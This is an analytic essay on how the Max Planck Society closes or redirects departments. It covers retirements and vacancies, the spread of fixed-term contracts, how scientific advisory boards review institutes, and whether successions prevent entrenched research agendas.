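In 2010 the Society turned its institute for metals research in Stuttgart into the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, adding a second site in Tübingen but keeping much of the old field. Of the seven directors listed in Gruss's booklet, the three in Tübingen worked on machine learning, computer vision and robotics, while the four in Stuttgart still studied materials or condensed matter physics. One of those four specialised in how metals and other solids change from one phase to another, a classic subject of metals research.

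The new name was therefore misleading at first, because most of the institute's directors did research that would have fitted under the old one. But the Society could start on intelligent systems before all of them had retired. This approach depends on having posts and money for additional directors, and the booklet does not explain where they came from.

### Do closures depend on vacant posts?

The history institute in Göttingen offers the clearest comparison between trying to close departments with and without sitting directors. In 1996 its two directors, Oexle and Lehmann, fought a proposal to close it, Oexle called Markl a social Darwinist, and the closure failed. By 2006 both men had retired and had not been replaced, and the Senate closed both departments.

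The 1996 and 2006 cases differed in more than their vacancies. In 1996 the Society wanted to save money, and the section could satisfy it by offering posts from elsewhere. In 2006 the section itself recommended closure after its search for successors had failed. The failed search left the departments vacant and was also a reason to doubt that they had a future.

The other proposals of 1996 partly fit the same pattern. In Ladenburg, the department without a director closed immediately, while closure of the other had to wait. Aeronomy, which was about to lose half its directors, lost almost half its posts. But the leadership had looked for institutes with upcoming retirements when it drew up its list, so it was to be expected that many of the closures coincided with retirements. Showing that vacancies make closure more likely to succeed would also require attempts to close departments whose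 directors were years from leaving, and the institute for history is the only clear example.

The attitude of each section explains the results of 1996 and 1997 at least as well as vacancies do. The biologists accepted the closures in their section and both institutes closed, while the other two sections resisted and their institutes survived in some form. Wickler's campaign failed without the support of enough fellow biologists, even though he was still in post, had a plan that his advisory board supported, and could call on politicians in Bavaria.

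Two older institutes for social research can be compared as cases in which directors were leaving anyway. Both were unusual for the Society, and Fromm notes that their founding was controversial inside and outside it. One, in Starnberg near Munich, studied living conditions in a world shaped by science and technology. Its founding director, the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, retired in 1980. His co-director, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, resigned the following year, and the Society closed the institute.

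The other institute, in Berlin, studied education and is now the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. It faced a similar situation in the 1970s. One director had left in 1974 without a successor, two more were due to retire in 1979 and 1980, and outside reviewers had criticised the institute's work. The Society's committees considered closing it but decided not to. They also rejected the departing directors' proposals to continue in the same fields. Instead they reorganised the institute so thoroughly that Fromm compares the result to a newly founded institute, and in 1980 the psychologist Paul Baltes became a director with a new research programme.

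A vacancy therefore makes closure easier but not inevitable. The Society has often preferred to change an institute's subject instead. That choice is easier to defend to a state government that wants to keep its research institutes. It also gives the people who would have to approve a closure less reason to fear that their own institutes will be next.

Waiting for vacancies delays the savings. The Senate decided in 1996 to close the institute in Ladenburg, but part of it was to stay open until 2003. In Tübingen the last department was not due to close until 2004, eight years after Markl's proposal. The Society needed to return posts by 2000, so a closure could come too late to help.

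## What happens to the staff and the unfinished research?

The Max Planck Society can close a department without mass redundancies mainly because most of the scientists have contracts that would soon end anyway. These contracts run out during the wind-down, when the department finishes its work, and the Society can then use the posts for other research. But a permanent scientist may hold a post for decades after the director who offered it has retired.

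### How fixed-term contracts spread

Fifty years ago most Max Planck scientists had permanent contracts. To find out why this changed, the historian Leendertz (2020), in *Wissenschaftler auf Zeit*, studied minutes and papers of the Senate, the Executive Committee and the Scientific Council from 1973 to 2002. Her staff figures cover scientists on core funding, without directors and nearly all doctoral candidates:

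| Year | Permanent | Fixed-term | Fixed-term share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1,275 | 238 | 15.7% |
| 1986 | 1,555 | 405 | 20.7% |
| 1996 | 1,494 | 786 | 34.5% |
| 2006 | 1,183 | 1,627 | 57.9% |
| 2016 | 1,286 | 2,896 | 69.2% |

(Leendertz gives a share of 22.4% for 1986, but her head counts give 20.7%.) Between 1986 and 2016 the number of permanent scientists fell by 17%, while the number on fixed-term contracts rose sevenfold. These figures exclude everyone paid from grants, so they don't directly reflect the short grants that people often blame for short contracts in German research.

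The Society's reasons changed over time. In the 1970s its President, Reimar Lüst, wanted scientists to keep moving between institutes, universities and industry. Universities had almost stopped expanding, and the number of Max Planck staff who left for a university post fell from 90 in 1975 to 27 in 1982. Lüst also doubted that people who had spent ten or fifteen years at one institute could switch to radically new methods, though he thought directors could.

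By 1986 the main worry was appointing new directors. Lüst's successor, Heinz Staab, told the assembled directors about an institute with three departments, two of which would soon need new heads. In one of these, seven of the eight scientists had permanent posts, and they would be 45 to 51 when their director retired. In the other, every scientist had a permanent post. Staab said he could not appoint a successor without at least three free posts to offer. At another institute, a director four years from retirement had given a permanent contract to a 29-year-old without a doctorate, which Staab called a lack of loyalty to the Society.

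Under employment law, Leendertz explains, the Society could not make permanent staff redundant even when it closed their institute, and had to employ them elsewhere. This contributed to the end of the institute in Starnberg. After Weizsäcker retired, his permanent staff still held many of the posts, and Habermas did not want to work with them. Buarque, Friedrich and colleagues report in *Dimensionen wissenschaftlichen Arbeitens*, a chapter in a history of the Society, that people called the staff whom a new director had to take over "Altlasten", a word for inherited burdens that Germans also use for contaminated land.

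For years the Society's leaders relied on persuasion. In 1990 the Scientific Council recommended a "balanced" mix of contracts, without giving a figure or binding anyone. Hubert Markl went further after his closure plans of 1996 ran into trouble. He told the Executive Committee in July 1997 that the discussions about closures had shown what problems a large permanent staff could cause. The following year the Senate adopted two rules:

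- At most half of an institute's core-funded scientists could have permanent contracts, unless the responsible vice-president agreed to more.
- Directors had to ensure that at least half of the scientists' posts in their own area were free when they retired.

Under the second rule, the department with eight scientists would have had four free posts for a new director instead of one. In 2006 the Society also stopped letting directors grant permanent contracts on their own and required all the directors of an institute to agree.

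### Did the Society need so many free posts?

The evidence that new directors demanded vacant posts is weaker than the Society's leaders implied. Its headquarters listed the main reasons 19 candidates turned down directorships between 1992 and 1998, and the staffing offered was decisive in only two cases. Private reasons, better counter-offers and reluctance to move to eastern Germany were each more common. However, the list includes only people who received an offer. Staab complained that he could not make an offer at all while permanent staff held the posts, and the list does not show how often that happened.

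A need for flexibility also cannot fully explain why the share of core-funded scientists on fixed-term contracts kept rising after 2000, when it was already 44.6%, or nearly half. By 2016 directors were offering far fewer permanent contracts than the rules allowed. Leendertz suggests that some directors had had bad experiences with staff they inherited, and that some institutes saw themselves partly as places of training, where people were supposed to move on. Fixed-term contracts also give directors more control, because staff depend on their director for an extension.

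Fixed-term contracts make it easier to change a department's subject once its director has gone, but they may make it harder for staff to challenge that subject while the director is there. In the invented protein department, a postdoctoral researcher who thinks the old method is obsolete has to tell the director, who decides on the researcher's next contract. New recruits may bring new ideas, as Lüst hoped, but the director chooses whom to hire.

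More recent figures suggest that fixed-term contracts are even more common among junior scientists. *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Dr. Andreas Keller* (Keller, 2026), a statement to the German parliament for the education union GEW, reports that 95.8% of Max Planck scientists in pay grade E13 had fixed-term contracts in 2024. The union calculated this figure from official data, excluding doctoral candidates. Postdoctoral researchers normally start in E13, so the share among all the Society's scientists is probably lower. Across Germany's four large non-university research organisations, the fixed-term share was 80.8% in E13 but 58.7% in grades E13 to E15 together.

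### A department's last years

The wind-down often begins before anyone has decided to close the department. Leendertz describes how departments with many fixed-term staff start to empty several years before the director retires, as contracts expire and people look for work elsewhere. The rest of the institute has to make up for the lost work, which is hardest at small institutes. In extreme cases, a new director arrives to find no scientists and needs several years to build a team. If the Society has not found a successor in time, the department and its resources can go unused for months or years. Leendertz bases this account on her own observations, since she knew of no survey of what the Society loses through staff turnover.

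These early departures remove some of the value of continuing a department in the same field before the Society has decided whether to do so. A successor in the same field can use an experienced team, but if most of the team has already left, the successor has to recruit and train people anyway, and a new subject takes little more staff time.

Doctoral candidates have the least room for delay, because they need a supervisor and often particular equipment until they finish. A common arrangement is a three-year contract with two possible extensions of six months. Max Planck PhDnet, the doctoral researchers' network, called instead for a guaranteed extension of a full year in its agenda for 2025 (*Meet the PhDnet Steering Group 2025*, 2025). A director who knows the retirement date can stop taking on candidates about four years ahead, but a director's unexpected move gives less notice. Jürgen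 Renn's department in Berlin closed two and a half years after the Society announced his appointment in Jena, so a candidate who had signed a three-year contract just before the announcement would still have had about six months left. As the employer, the Society can let such a contract run on, but it has to arrange supervision.

Postdoctoral researchers can more easily take a project with them, but they have less time to settle anywhere. German law generally limits fixed-term contracts for academic training to six years after the doctorate. A wind-down may use up much of that time, and moving to another institute does not restart the limit. Many leave the country. Max Planck PostdocNet's *The Max Planck Survey Report 2024* covers 872 postdocs at 74 institutes. Of these, 74% were immigrants, and only a quarter of the international postdocs were sure they wanted to stay in Germany.

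Group leaders run their own teams, sometimes inside a director's department. A leader whose contract and budget come from elsewhere in the institute may be able to continue after the department closes, but one who depends on the director's budget probably cannot. Group leaders can also help finish a department's work, as Matteo Valleriani did in Renn's.

Permanent technical staff are likely to stay with the Society. The Society reports that its institutes and headquarters employed 9,024 people in technology and administration at the end of 2024. A technician who runs a workshop for several departments may hardly be affected when one of them closes, but someone who has spent twenty years maintaining a single specialised instrument is much harder to place. Not all of these jobs are permanent. In 2006 the Society's central works council, which represents employees, complained that institutes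 were giving non-scientific staff fixed-term contracts simply because the law allowed it.

The retired director may keep an emeritus group, a small team that continues working at the institute. This can give the last doctoral candidates time to finish and the director time to write up results that would otherwise go unpublished. But the larger the group is and the longer it lasts, the fewer rooms and the less money the closure frees for new research.

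### Data and instruments

A dataset or an instrument can outlast the contracts of everyone who understands it. Staff representatives raised the loss of knowledge in a paper for the Senate in 2000. Six years later the works council added that fixed-term staff had to look for their next job even when they should have been securing their research results. This is a particular danger when a department is winding down, because sorting data and recording how an instrument behaves count for little with a future employer.

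A space mission may need its scientists' expertise for two decades. In 1996, when Markl proposed closing the institute for aeronomy, its scientists were preparing for the Rosetta comet mission, which launched in 2004, reached its comet in 2014 and ended in 2016. Even if the institute had been wound down over five or six years, it would have closed before the launch.

Unfinished work of this kind is a good reason to keep a team together, but it also gives departments a way to avoid closure. A director could join one long project after another, so that some commitment would still have years to run whenever the director retired. The Society can limit this by protecting the project rather than the whole department. It did something similar when it kept the Seewiesen institute's bird research.

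### The staff's objection

Staff representatives have argued since the 1970s that the Society's flexibility harms people with little job security. In 2000 they told the Senate that the Society now mainly offered scientists a temporary chance to qualify for a career elsewhere. They asked for statistics on what became of those who left, but did not get them. The works council said in 2006 that some institutes were proud to have more than 90% of their scientists on fixed-term contracts, and correctly predicted that the overall share would keep rising.

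Keller makes a similar case today, arguing that insecure contracts encourage abuse of power and harm the continuity and quality of research. In 2020, nearly half of fixed-term contracts for scientists at Germany's non-university institutes ran for a year or less, according to a government-commissioned evaluation he cites.

The Society has defended fixed-term posts as a way to give more young scientists a chance and leave room for new directors and subjects. The first claim has some support. The number of core-funded scientists below director level rose from about 1,500 in 1976 to almost 4,200 in 2016, and Leendertz accepts that opportunities to work at the Society after a doctorate improved greatly. But much of that growth came from a larger budget, which could also have paid for more permanent posts. The Society's leaders also claimed that fixed-term contracts improved research quality,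 but Leendertz found no evidence for this in the debates she studied.

In the Max Planck PostdocNet survey, four out of five postdocs recommended doing a postdoc at the Society, yet 28% showed signs of moderate to severe depression, about three times the rate among Germans of the same age. The survey cannot show how much of this is due to their contracts. Most respondents opposed a legal limit on years in fixed-term posts, which forces people out sooner if there are no permanent posts for them to move into. In their comments, supporters and opponents alike most often asked for more permanent posts, especially for scientists who do not lead a group.

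Attempts to soften the effects go back to 1974, when the Society recommended that institutes discuss career prospects with fixed-term scientists before the last third of their contract. More recently, its *Max Planck Postdoc Program* has offered contracts of at least three years with a supervision agreement. Its *Lise Meitner Research Group* posts, which are for women, are on a tenure track, so a successful group leader can move into a permanent position.

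The federal and state governments guaranteed budget increases from 2005 and expected the research organisations to create more permanent positions in return. Over the next decade the Society added 103 permanent scientists and 1,269 on fixed-term contracts. In their latest monitoring report, the governments again call for action on fixed-term employment, especially at the Max Planck Society. Keller objects that the targets are vague and that missing them has no consequences. In May 2026 the federal research ministry proposed minimum contract lengths in a draft reform of the law on academic employment (BMFTR, 2026).

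Longer contracts would slow wind-downs but need not prevent closures. If every postdoc had a contract of at least three years, a department could still close on schedule by stopping hiring three years beforehand. The Society would have to decide on the department's future earlier, when it could still consult the people who know its work best.

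## What does a scientific advisory board examine, and what can its report change?

The scientific advisory board is the main outside check on a department between its director's appointment and retirement. The board visits every three years, so a director who serves for twenty years meets it six or seven times. It assesses the research and recommends changes, but it cannot order any. If the board judges a department's performance clearly negative, the Society can cut the department's budget, but only as part of a broader review held every six years, and normally by no more than a quarter.

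The Max Planck Society has set up these boards since the 1970s, and every institute now has one, according to the overview in its *Scientific Advisory Boards*. In a 2011 speech printed in the Society's booklet, Peter Gruss, then President, mentioned the boards when he explained how far the Harnack principle had weakened. He said that directors now led institutes jointly and that an international board regularly reviewed their work.

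According to the Max Planck Society's *Evaluation* (2019), about 830 scientists belonged to the boards at that time. The Society held up to 30 visits a year, and more than 300 experts took part without pay.

### Choosing the reviewers

Under the Max Planck Society's rules of March 2023, a review begins when the institute sends the vice-president for its section at least twice as many nominees as there are board seats to fill, with a short reason for each. About a third of the members should be new at each visit, so an institute with a board of nine would nominate at least six people for three seats. Every scientist whose work the board will assess individually should help draw up the list, so that any ties to the nominees become known.

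The vice-president checks the proposed reviewers for conflicts of interest and can reject some, ask for more names, or add others. The President makes the final choice and may depart from these proposals. The institute can then raise concerns, for example that a reviewer lacks expertise or that nobody on the board knows one of the institute's fields, but it has no veto.

A board normally has five to fifteen members. Together they should cover the institute's research, and some should work in areas less closely connected to it. The President should not newly appoint retired scientists or anyone from a nearby research institution. Members serve for six years, which can be extended once by three years. The chair has no fixed term, because the Society wants someone available between visits.

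Some ties generally bar a scientist from the board, or from assessing a particular department:

- a close family relationship or marriage
- a supervisory relationship, up to and including the postdoctoral stage, until six years after it ended
- close scientific or business collaboration that is under way or planned
- mutual reviewing within a year before or after the visit
- an imminent move to the institute

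The President decides case by case on less clear-cut possible conflicts of interest, including joint publications in the previous six years, research stays at the institute, and competition between the reviewer and the scientists under review. A board member who becomes a candidate for a Max Planck directorship must step aside until the Society has made its decision.

### What the board sees and asks

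Before the visit, the institute writes a status report. Each department has up to ten pages to describe its research and plans, and each junior research group has five. The scientists list their publications and mark up to five as the most important, and the board should receive those in full. The report also covers staff, budgets, outside grants and upcoming retirements. In 2019 the complete documents were between 100 and 600 pages long, depending on the size of the institute.

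Much of what the board knows about a department therefore comes from the department itself. Board members can ask for further information and question the scientists in person during the visit. The managing director drafts the programme for the visit, the vice-president has to approve it, and the chair of the board can ask for changes.

The Society's sample programme lasts three days. On the first day, the managing director reports on the institute and the directors begin to present their research. On the second, the board hears more presentations and holds separate discussions with doctoral researchers, postdocs and the leaders of junior groups. In these discussions, staff on fixed-term contracts may voice criticism that they would not raise with their director. On the third day, the board deliberates alone, then gives its conclusions to the vice-president and the directors.

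The board assesses scientific performance, management and leadership. For each department, it considers how significant and original the research is, whether the plans for the next few years are coherent, whether the staff and money suit the programme's goals, and how well the director supervises junior researchers. Reviewers should rely mainly on their own qualitative judgement, and they do not award grades. They must also take into account that scientists who try something new may fail.

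These questions partly take a department's goals for granted. A board that follows them closely will find out whether a department has enough money for its programme, but need not consider whether a different programme would use that money better. For the institute as a whole, the board does consider which ideas and fields have the most potential, and whether to propose restructuring. It can therefore suggest that a department's subject is no longer promising, but it does not have to judge this for every department.

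### From the report to the next visit

The chair has two months after the visit to send the board's report to the President. The report covers the institute as a whole and then each department and group separately. If the members disagree about a conclusion, the chair must record the different opinions. The chair must also mark any recommendation or question that the board expects to be answered.

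The President forwards the report to the institute's directors and asks for a detailed response, which goes to the chair of the board. At the next visit, the institute has to explain what it did about the recommendations, both in its status report and in the managing director's opening talk. A director may reject the board's advice, but has to defend that decision to a group in which about two-thirds of the members took part in the previous review.

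For especially serious problems, the chair writes a confidential letter to the President in addition to the report. The institute's directors do not receive the letter, but the person concerned has a chance to discuss its contents. For example, if the board believes that a director has lost control of a large department and is neglecting the doctoral candidates, the chair can say so plainly in the letter without exposing the director to colleagues. The report must still allude to the problem, and the two documents must not contradict each other.

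The President can order an extra review of an institute or a particular research area before the usual three years are up, for example if something has gone wrong. The President can also shorten the interval to two years, especially for institutes that are being built up or are in transition.

### The extended evaluation

Every six years, usually at every second visit, the board carries out an extended evaluation. This evaluation covers the past six years instead of three and gives more weight to assessing performance than to offering advice. The Society also compares the institute with others in its research field, a group of institutes that work on related subjects and can belong to different sections.

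At least two outside scientists, known as rapporteurs, attend the board meetings at all the institutes in a research field. They mainly compare how the boards worked and consider the future of the field. They can report, for example, that one board questioned its institute's plans thoroughly while another accepted similar plans with little discussion. They may add limited comments on each institute's research, but they do not separately assess the institute.

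After all the visits, a Research Field Commission discusses the results. It consists of the rapporteurs, the chairs of the advisory boards, the section chair and the responsible vice-president, who leads the meeting. The commission can recommend that the Society restructure the field or move resources within it. The vice-president presents its results to the Senate, and the section should invite its members to the next meeting of the perspective commission.

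Comparing institutes can reveal problems that a board reviewing only one would miss. For instance, two boards might each describe a department as excellent, although one department costs twice as much as the other and produces similar results. According to the *Scientific Advisory Board* page of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies (MPIfG), the comparison covers research performance, output and the money invested. It also includes institutions outside the Society, in Germany and abroad.

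But the commission compares institutes and discusses resources within only one research field. It might recommend moving money from one astrophysics institute to another, though it is less able to judge whether the Society should spend less on astrophysics and more on computer science.

By Gruss's account, the Society began to plan beyond single institutes after the system evaluation of 1999, which also covered the German Research Foundation (DFG), a funder of research grants. Wilhelm Krull was responsible for the international commission's report, *Forschungsförderung in Deutschland* (1999). Reviews in the extended evaluation also go beyond single institutes, but Gruss's account does not show that criticism from the commission led to this change.

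The idea of regular review predates 1999. Krull (1995), in *The Max Planck experience of evaluation*, stressed the need to assess current research at regular intervals and the importance of evaluation before the Society commits its resources.

### What a negative assessment can cost

A board's recommendations do not affect a director's right to choose the department's research. Under a principle in the Society's 2019 brochure, evaluators' suggestions "must not be forced upon those whom they are evaluating". If a board thinks a department should abandon its main method, the board can explain why, but the director can keep using it.

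The Max Planck Society can cut the department's budget after a clearly negative assessment in an extended evaluation. The President can propose a cut, and the Executive Committee decides. The Society's *Regelungen für das Fachbeiratswesen und Leitlinien für die Evaluation* (2023), binding only in German, limits the cut "in der Regel" (as a rule) to 25% of the planned budget, which leaves room for a larger cut in an exceptional case.

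The rules do not define "clearly negative". Since boards do not award grades, the President has to judge from the report's wording whether the assessment qualifies. This may be difficult if reviewers are polite. A reviewer who calls a department "good" may mean it as praise or as a warning that it falls short of the Society's standards.

As an illustration of the limit, a 25% cut would take €1 million a year from a hypothetical department with an annual budget of €4 million, leaving it with €3 million. That budget is realistic in scale because, according to The Scientist's *MPG announces cuts* (2003), the Society expected to save €50 million a year by closing 12 departments and one institute, an average of about €3.8 million for each of the 13 units.

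The effect on its research could be greater than this suggests. If permanent staff, maintenance and other fixed costs take up €2 million, the cut halves the money left for everything else, including new equipment and contracts for young researchers. The director would need that money to take the research in a new direction. A cut could therefore make a department smaller without making it more innovative, since the director can spend what remains on the same subject.

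The timing also limits what the Society can save. In the earlier example of a department that measures proteins, a cheaper technique appeared when the director was 52. Suppose the next extended evaluation takes place three years later, the board's assessment is clearly negative, and the cut takes effect immediately. The director still has twelve years until retirement at 67. Ignoring inflation, the department would receive these amounts in that time:

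| Decision | Annual budget | Total over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | €4 million | €48 million |
| One cut of 25% | €3 million | €36 million |
| A second cut of 25% after six years | €3 million, then €2.25 million | €31.5 million |

The last row assumes that the Executive Committee may repeat a cut, which the rules neither explicitly allow nor forbid. Even then, the department would receive almost two-thirds of its original funding over the period. The Society would need four cuts of €1 million to pay for one new department of the same size.

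The possibility of a cut may influence directors even if the Society rarely imposes one. A director who expects a critical review might change course beforehand to avoid losing €1 million a year and the embarrassment that would come with it. Outsiders would find this effect hard to detect, because the change would look like the director's own decision.

### How grant review differs

Grant reviewers usually judge a plan before the work begins and compare it with competing proposals. An advisory board also examines a department's plans, but it pays more attention to what the department has already achieved and has no competing proposals to consider.

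If the department with €4 million a year got all of that money from four equal grants, one failed renewal would cost it €1 million a year, as much as a Max Planck department can normally lose after a clearly negative assessment. If all four renewals failed, the department would have no money left.

An advisory board also has advantages over grant reviewers. It can examine results rather than proposed work, and it can talk to doctoral researchers about their supervision. Directors have less reason than grant applicants to present every project as a success, because admitting a failure will not normally lead to their department's closure.

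However, board members never have to choose between a department and another use of its money. They may sincerely praise its research even though another scientist could achieve more with the same €4 million. The extended evaluation compares the department with existing institutes, so it may miss a young researcher who has a better idea but no institute.

The Society does use competitive review, similar to grant review, to award part of its own budget to new projects and groups. The President's Strategic Innovation Fund compares proposed projects with one another and supports particularly original ones, and Max Planck Research Groups receive money only after a successful review. Directors, however, don't have to compete again for their core funding.

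### How independent are the reviewers?

An institute that nominates its own reviewers can choose sympathetic ones. Having to submit two names per seat reduces its control over who is appointed, but does not guarantee a range of opinions. If all six nominees for three seats admire the directors' approach, it makes little difference which three the President picks. The vice-president can add more critical reviewers, but may know less about the field than the directors who drew up the list.

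The Society acknowledges part of this problem in its 2019 brochure. It says that a highly specialised subject may have only a few outstanding experts, and that the links between them can be closer than an objective evaluation would ideally allow. The Society argues that reviewers need to know the work well to judge it. This is a strong reason to include specialists, but it gives less support for letting the institute nominate them.

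The conflict-of-interest rules deal with personal ties better than with shared beliefs. A former doctoral student of the director must wait six years before joining the board. Someone who has never met the director but has built a career on the same method can join immediately, even though judging the method obsolete would also damage that reviewer's own work. The Society tries to counter this by appointing some scientists from less closely related areas. They may be more willing to question the whole approach, but may also defer to the specialists on technical points.

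A reviewer with a competing method may also be biased against a department and underestimate the director's work. This is one reason the President considers competition case by case. Banning every competitor would be unwise, since competitors are often best able to spot a weakness.

Scientists in a small field also judge one another repeatedly. The Society's directors take part in evaluations at universities and other research organisations, which the brochure describes as a mutual exchange. The rules exclude reviewers who evaluate one another within a year of the visit, but a reviewer who criticises a director now may still need that director's support five years later.

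The rapporteurs offer a more independent view. They must not sit on a board in the research field they compare, should not have done so in the previous six years, and should be first-time rapporteurs if possible. They can see whether one board has been much more lenient than the others. But institutes may propose rapporteurs too, and the Research Field Commission includes the chairs of the boards whose work it discusses.

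The Leibniz Association, another group of German research institutes, chooses experts differently. According to its *Leibniz Senate Evaluation Procedure Basic Principles without attachments*, the chairs of the review board select them, and the institute can then comment on possible conflicts of interest and on whether the experts cover its main areas. The Max Planck Society could adopt a similar arrangement and still appoint specialists, though someone would have to find them.

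Confidentiality makes it hard to tell how well these safeguards work. Board members must keep the status report, their discussions and their recommendations secret indefinitely. Secrecy may encourage them to be frank, particularly about colleagues they will meet again, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing a board's advice with what the institute did next. Staff at the institute receive only a general account, although leaders of junior groups have a right to the part of the report that concerns them.

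The public therefore tends to hear about a review from the institute under review. In June 2026, the Max-Planck-Institut für Kohlenforschung announced in *The institute wins over the advisory board* (2026) that its scientists had once again convinced the board of their excellent work. This may be accurate, but an institute could publish a similar announcement after a report that combined general praise with serious criticism of one department, and readers would not know about the criticism.

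### What have reviews changed?

The Max Planck Society states in its *Jahresbericht 2021* that it closes or reorients institutes and departments "primarily" through its evaluation procedures. However, it also counts the examination of candidates and research plans before an appointment as evaluation, so the statement could be true even if advisory boards rarely led to a closure or a new subject.

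Neither the 2023 rules nor the 2019 brochure gives an example of a department that lost money after a negative assessment. Such cuts may have happened without becoming public, since the reports are confidential and outsiders might notice only that a department had hired fewer people.

More is known about the closures of 2003, which followed a freeze in the Society's public funding. According to the journal Genome Biology (2003), the Society set priorities by considering where it could expect breakthroughs in the next few years and how relevant the research was to human needs. It planned to close departments in lower-priority areas if their directors were about to retire. Under these criteria, a department with excellent reviews could close while a weaker one in a priority area survived. Board reports may have helped the Society choose its priorities, but the immediate reasons for the closures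 were money and retirements.

In the 1990s, too, the advisory board's support could not protect Wolfgang Wickler's institute in Seewiesen once the institute's own section had abandoned it.

Boards probably have more influence when a director is about to retire. Four years before the retirement, the Society asks the institute for a plan for the department's future research. The board normally visits every three years, so at least one visit should fall within that period. Its guiding questions include the institute's prospects after upcoming retirements. Board members do not take part in the appointment procedure, so the appointment commission has to rely on their written reports. But a critical report at this stage can support a change of subject without anyone having to overrule a director with many years left to serve.

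The reorganisation of what is now the Max Planck Institute for Human Development fits this pattern, because the outside reviewers' criticism in the 1970s came when directors were leaving and the Society could act on it.

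## Does this prevent entrenched research agendas?

The Max Planck Society can stop a research programme from outlasting the director who favours it. It is much less able to end one before that director leaves, and groups of like-minded directors have shaped its choice of fields for generations. Change can happen at three levels: a director may switch topic while in post, the Society may give a department to someone in another field when its director leaves, and the mix of subjects across all the institutes may shift. There can be frequent change at one level and very little at another.

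### Within a director's term

A director doesn't need a funder's permission to take up a new topic, or anyone's permission to keep an old one. Sociological work on secure funding is mainly about the freedom to start something new.

In *Beyond breakthrough research*, Grit Laudel and Jochen Gläser (2014) examined projects funded by the European Research Council, which gives individual scientists larger and longer grants than most funders do. They concluded that some research is important for its field but hard to pay for with ordinary project grants, and that a system dominated by such grants may make research less varied. For example, a physicist who needs four years to build an apparatus that might not work is badly placed to apply for a three-year grant, whereas a Max Planck director could start building it without one.

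Thomas Heinze and colleagues reached a similar view in *Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research* (2009), based on twenty case studies of highly creative work in nanotechnology and human genetics. The groups tended to be small, with stable funding and access to a variety of technical skills. Heinze and colleagues warned that creative research could suffer if competitive grants displaced flexible institutional money.

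All twenty cases were successes, however. They suggest that creative groups often have stable funding, but not how often stable funding leads to creative work. A group that had the same security but kept repeating its earlier work would not be in the sample. Entrenchment depends on how long securely funded scientists stay with a topic that no longer produces useful results, which is separate from whether they can start a risky one.

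The Society's past includes both kinds of behaviour. *Metamorphosen und Kontinuitäten* (Kocka, Reinhardt and Renn, 2024), the concluding chapter of a history of the Society, describes how developmental biology spread through the Biology and Medicine Section. The subject was marginal until the late 1960s, but by the 1980s about 50 Scientific Members were working on questions of development. Molecular biologists had moved into the subject, and developmental biologists had adopted molecular methods. Some of the 50 were probably new appointments, so the figure overstates how many directors changed direction in mid-career. Those who did were joining a field that was growing worldwide, which is easier than leaving a declining one with no obvious alternative.

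When nuclear research ran into a crisis, the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Mainz looked for a new direction for more than ten years without finding one. In 1968 the meteorologist Christian Junge arrived from the United States and began to study the atmosphere, and his work grew into the Society's research on the Earth as a system. The institute had been free to change, and apparently willing, but it needed a new person to do so.

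Growth may also make a department harder to redirect. In 1985 the sociologist Renate Mayntz published a study based on interviews with the Society's directors. As Buarque and colleagues summarise it, the head of a small institute of up to about 30 people usually took part in the research and led it closely towards a shared goal. Few could keep this up for more than a few years. After that, tasks became routine, and the head delegated more and did less research. The average institute grew from 34 employees in 1950 to 86 in 1970, so more directors must have faced this problem. A director who no longer does research may be slower to notice that a method is becoming outdated, and in a larger department more people's skills depend on that method.

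Directors have also defended their job security. Kocka and colleagues report that the Scientific Members resisted the fixed terms and regular reviews that the 1972 statutes were meant to introduce for directors. Directorships are formally limited to seven years, but they are renewed by default.

### The claim that 80% of successors change field

By the Society's own count, 80% of newly appointed directors do not work in their predecessor's field. If only a substantial change of subject counts as a change of field, this would be strong evidence against entrenchment, because most programmes would lose their department when their director left.

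The figure appears in a diagram caption in the booklet of Peter Gruss's speeches that the Max Planck Society published. The diagram is about the work of the perspective commissions and sits next to a speech Gruss gave in February 2009. The caption does not give the years covered, the number of appointments, the counting method or the meaning of "field", so nobody outside the Society can check the figure from the booklet.

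The 80% figure might include all directors of newly founded institutes as working in a different field, even though they have no predecessor, but this would make little difference. The booklet records 204 appointments between July 2002 and May 2014. If the 80% referred to these, it would represent about 163 people. Removing the 23 directors shown at new institutes would leave 140 out of 181, or 77%. Excluding directors of new departments at existing institutes could lower the figure further, but probably not enough to overturn the claim.

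The definition of a field matters far more. In 1962 the botanist Joseph Straub succeeded Wilhelm Rudorf, a traditional plant breeder, at the institute for breeding research and moved it towards cell research and biotechnology. Classifying directors by the organisms they studied might show no change of field here, while classifying them by method would show a radical one. Conversely, if a department moves from studying viruses to studying embryos, but both directors explain their subject through the same kinds of molecules, its topic has changed more than its approach.

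The percentage is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If fields are defined narrowly enough, almost any two scientists work in different ones. Suppose that 95% of randomly chosen pairs of directors from the same section worked in different fields. If 80% of successors then worked in a different field from their predecessor, the Society would be choosing people in their predecessor's field four times as often as chance would (20% against 5%).

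A better test would compare what the scientists actually published:

1. List every department whose director left during a chosen period, including departments that closed.
2. Measure how much the successor's publications in the first five years overlap with the predecessor's in the last five, for instance by counting the references they share.
3. Do the same for pairs of directors from the same section who did not succeed one another.
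4. Ask specialists who do not know which pairs are which to judge whether the questions and methods differ.

The claim that this system prevents entrenched research agendas would hold if successors resembled their predecessors about as little as other directors do, and fail if most successors cited the same literature and worked on the same questions under a new departmental name. Closed departments also need to be included, because counting only successors would leave them out even though closure ends a programme more completely than a new appointment does.

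Even a sound figure of 80% would leave a problem of timing. Suppose that directors serve for twenty years and that a field is equally likely to lose its promise at any point in the term. The department then waits ten years on average for the next succession. If one succession in five continued the old field regardless of its merits, some departments would wait another twenty years or more, and the average would rise to fifteen:

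10 + 20 × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 15 years

The fraction is the average number of extra full terms. The real delay should be shorter, since some directors change course themselves and the Society is presumably more likely to continue a promising field than a weak one. But even if departments often change direction when a director is succeeded, that can't make up for a long wait beforehand.

### Clusters across the Society

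A department can also change its topic while the Society as a whole stays much the same. Kocka and colleagues use "cluster" for a group of departments and institutes that work on related subjects and are linked by shared origins, informal networks and seats on the same commissions. Clusters do not appear in the Society's statutes, but they have greatly influenced its appointments and new institutes.

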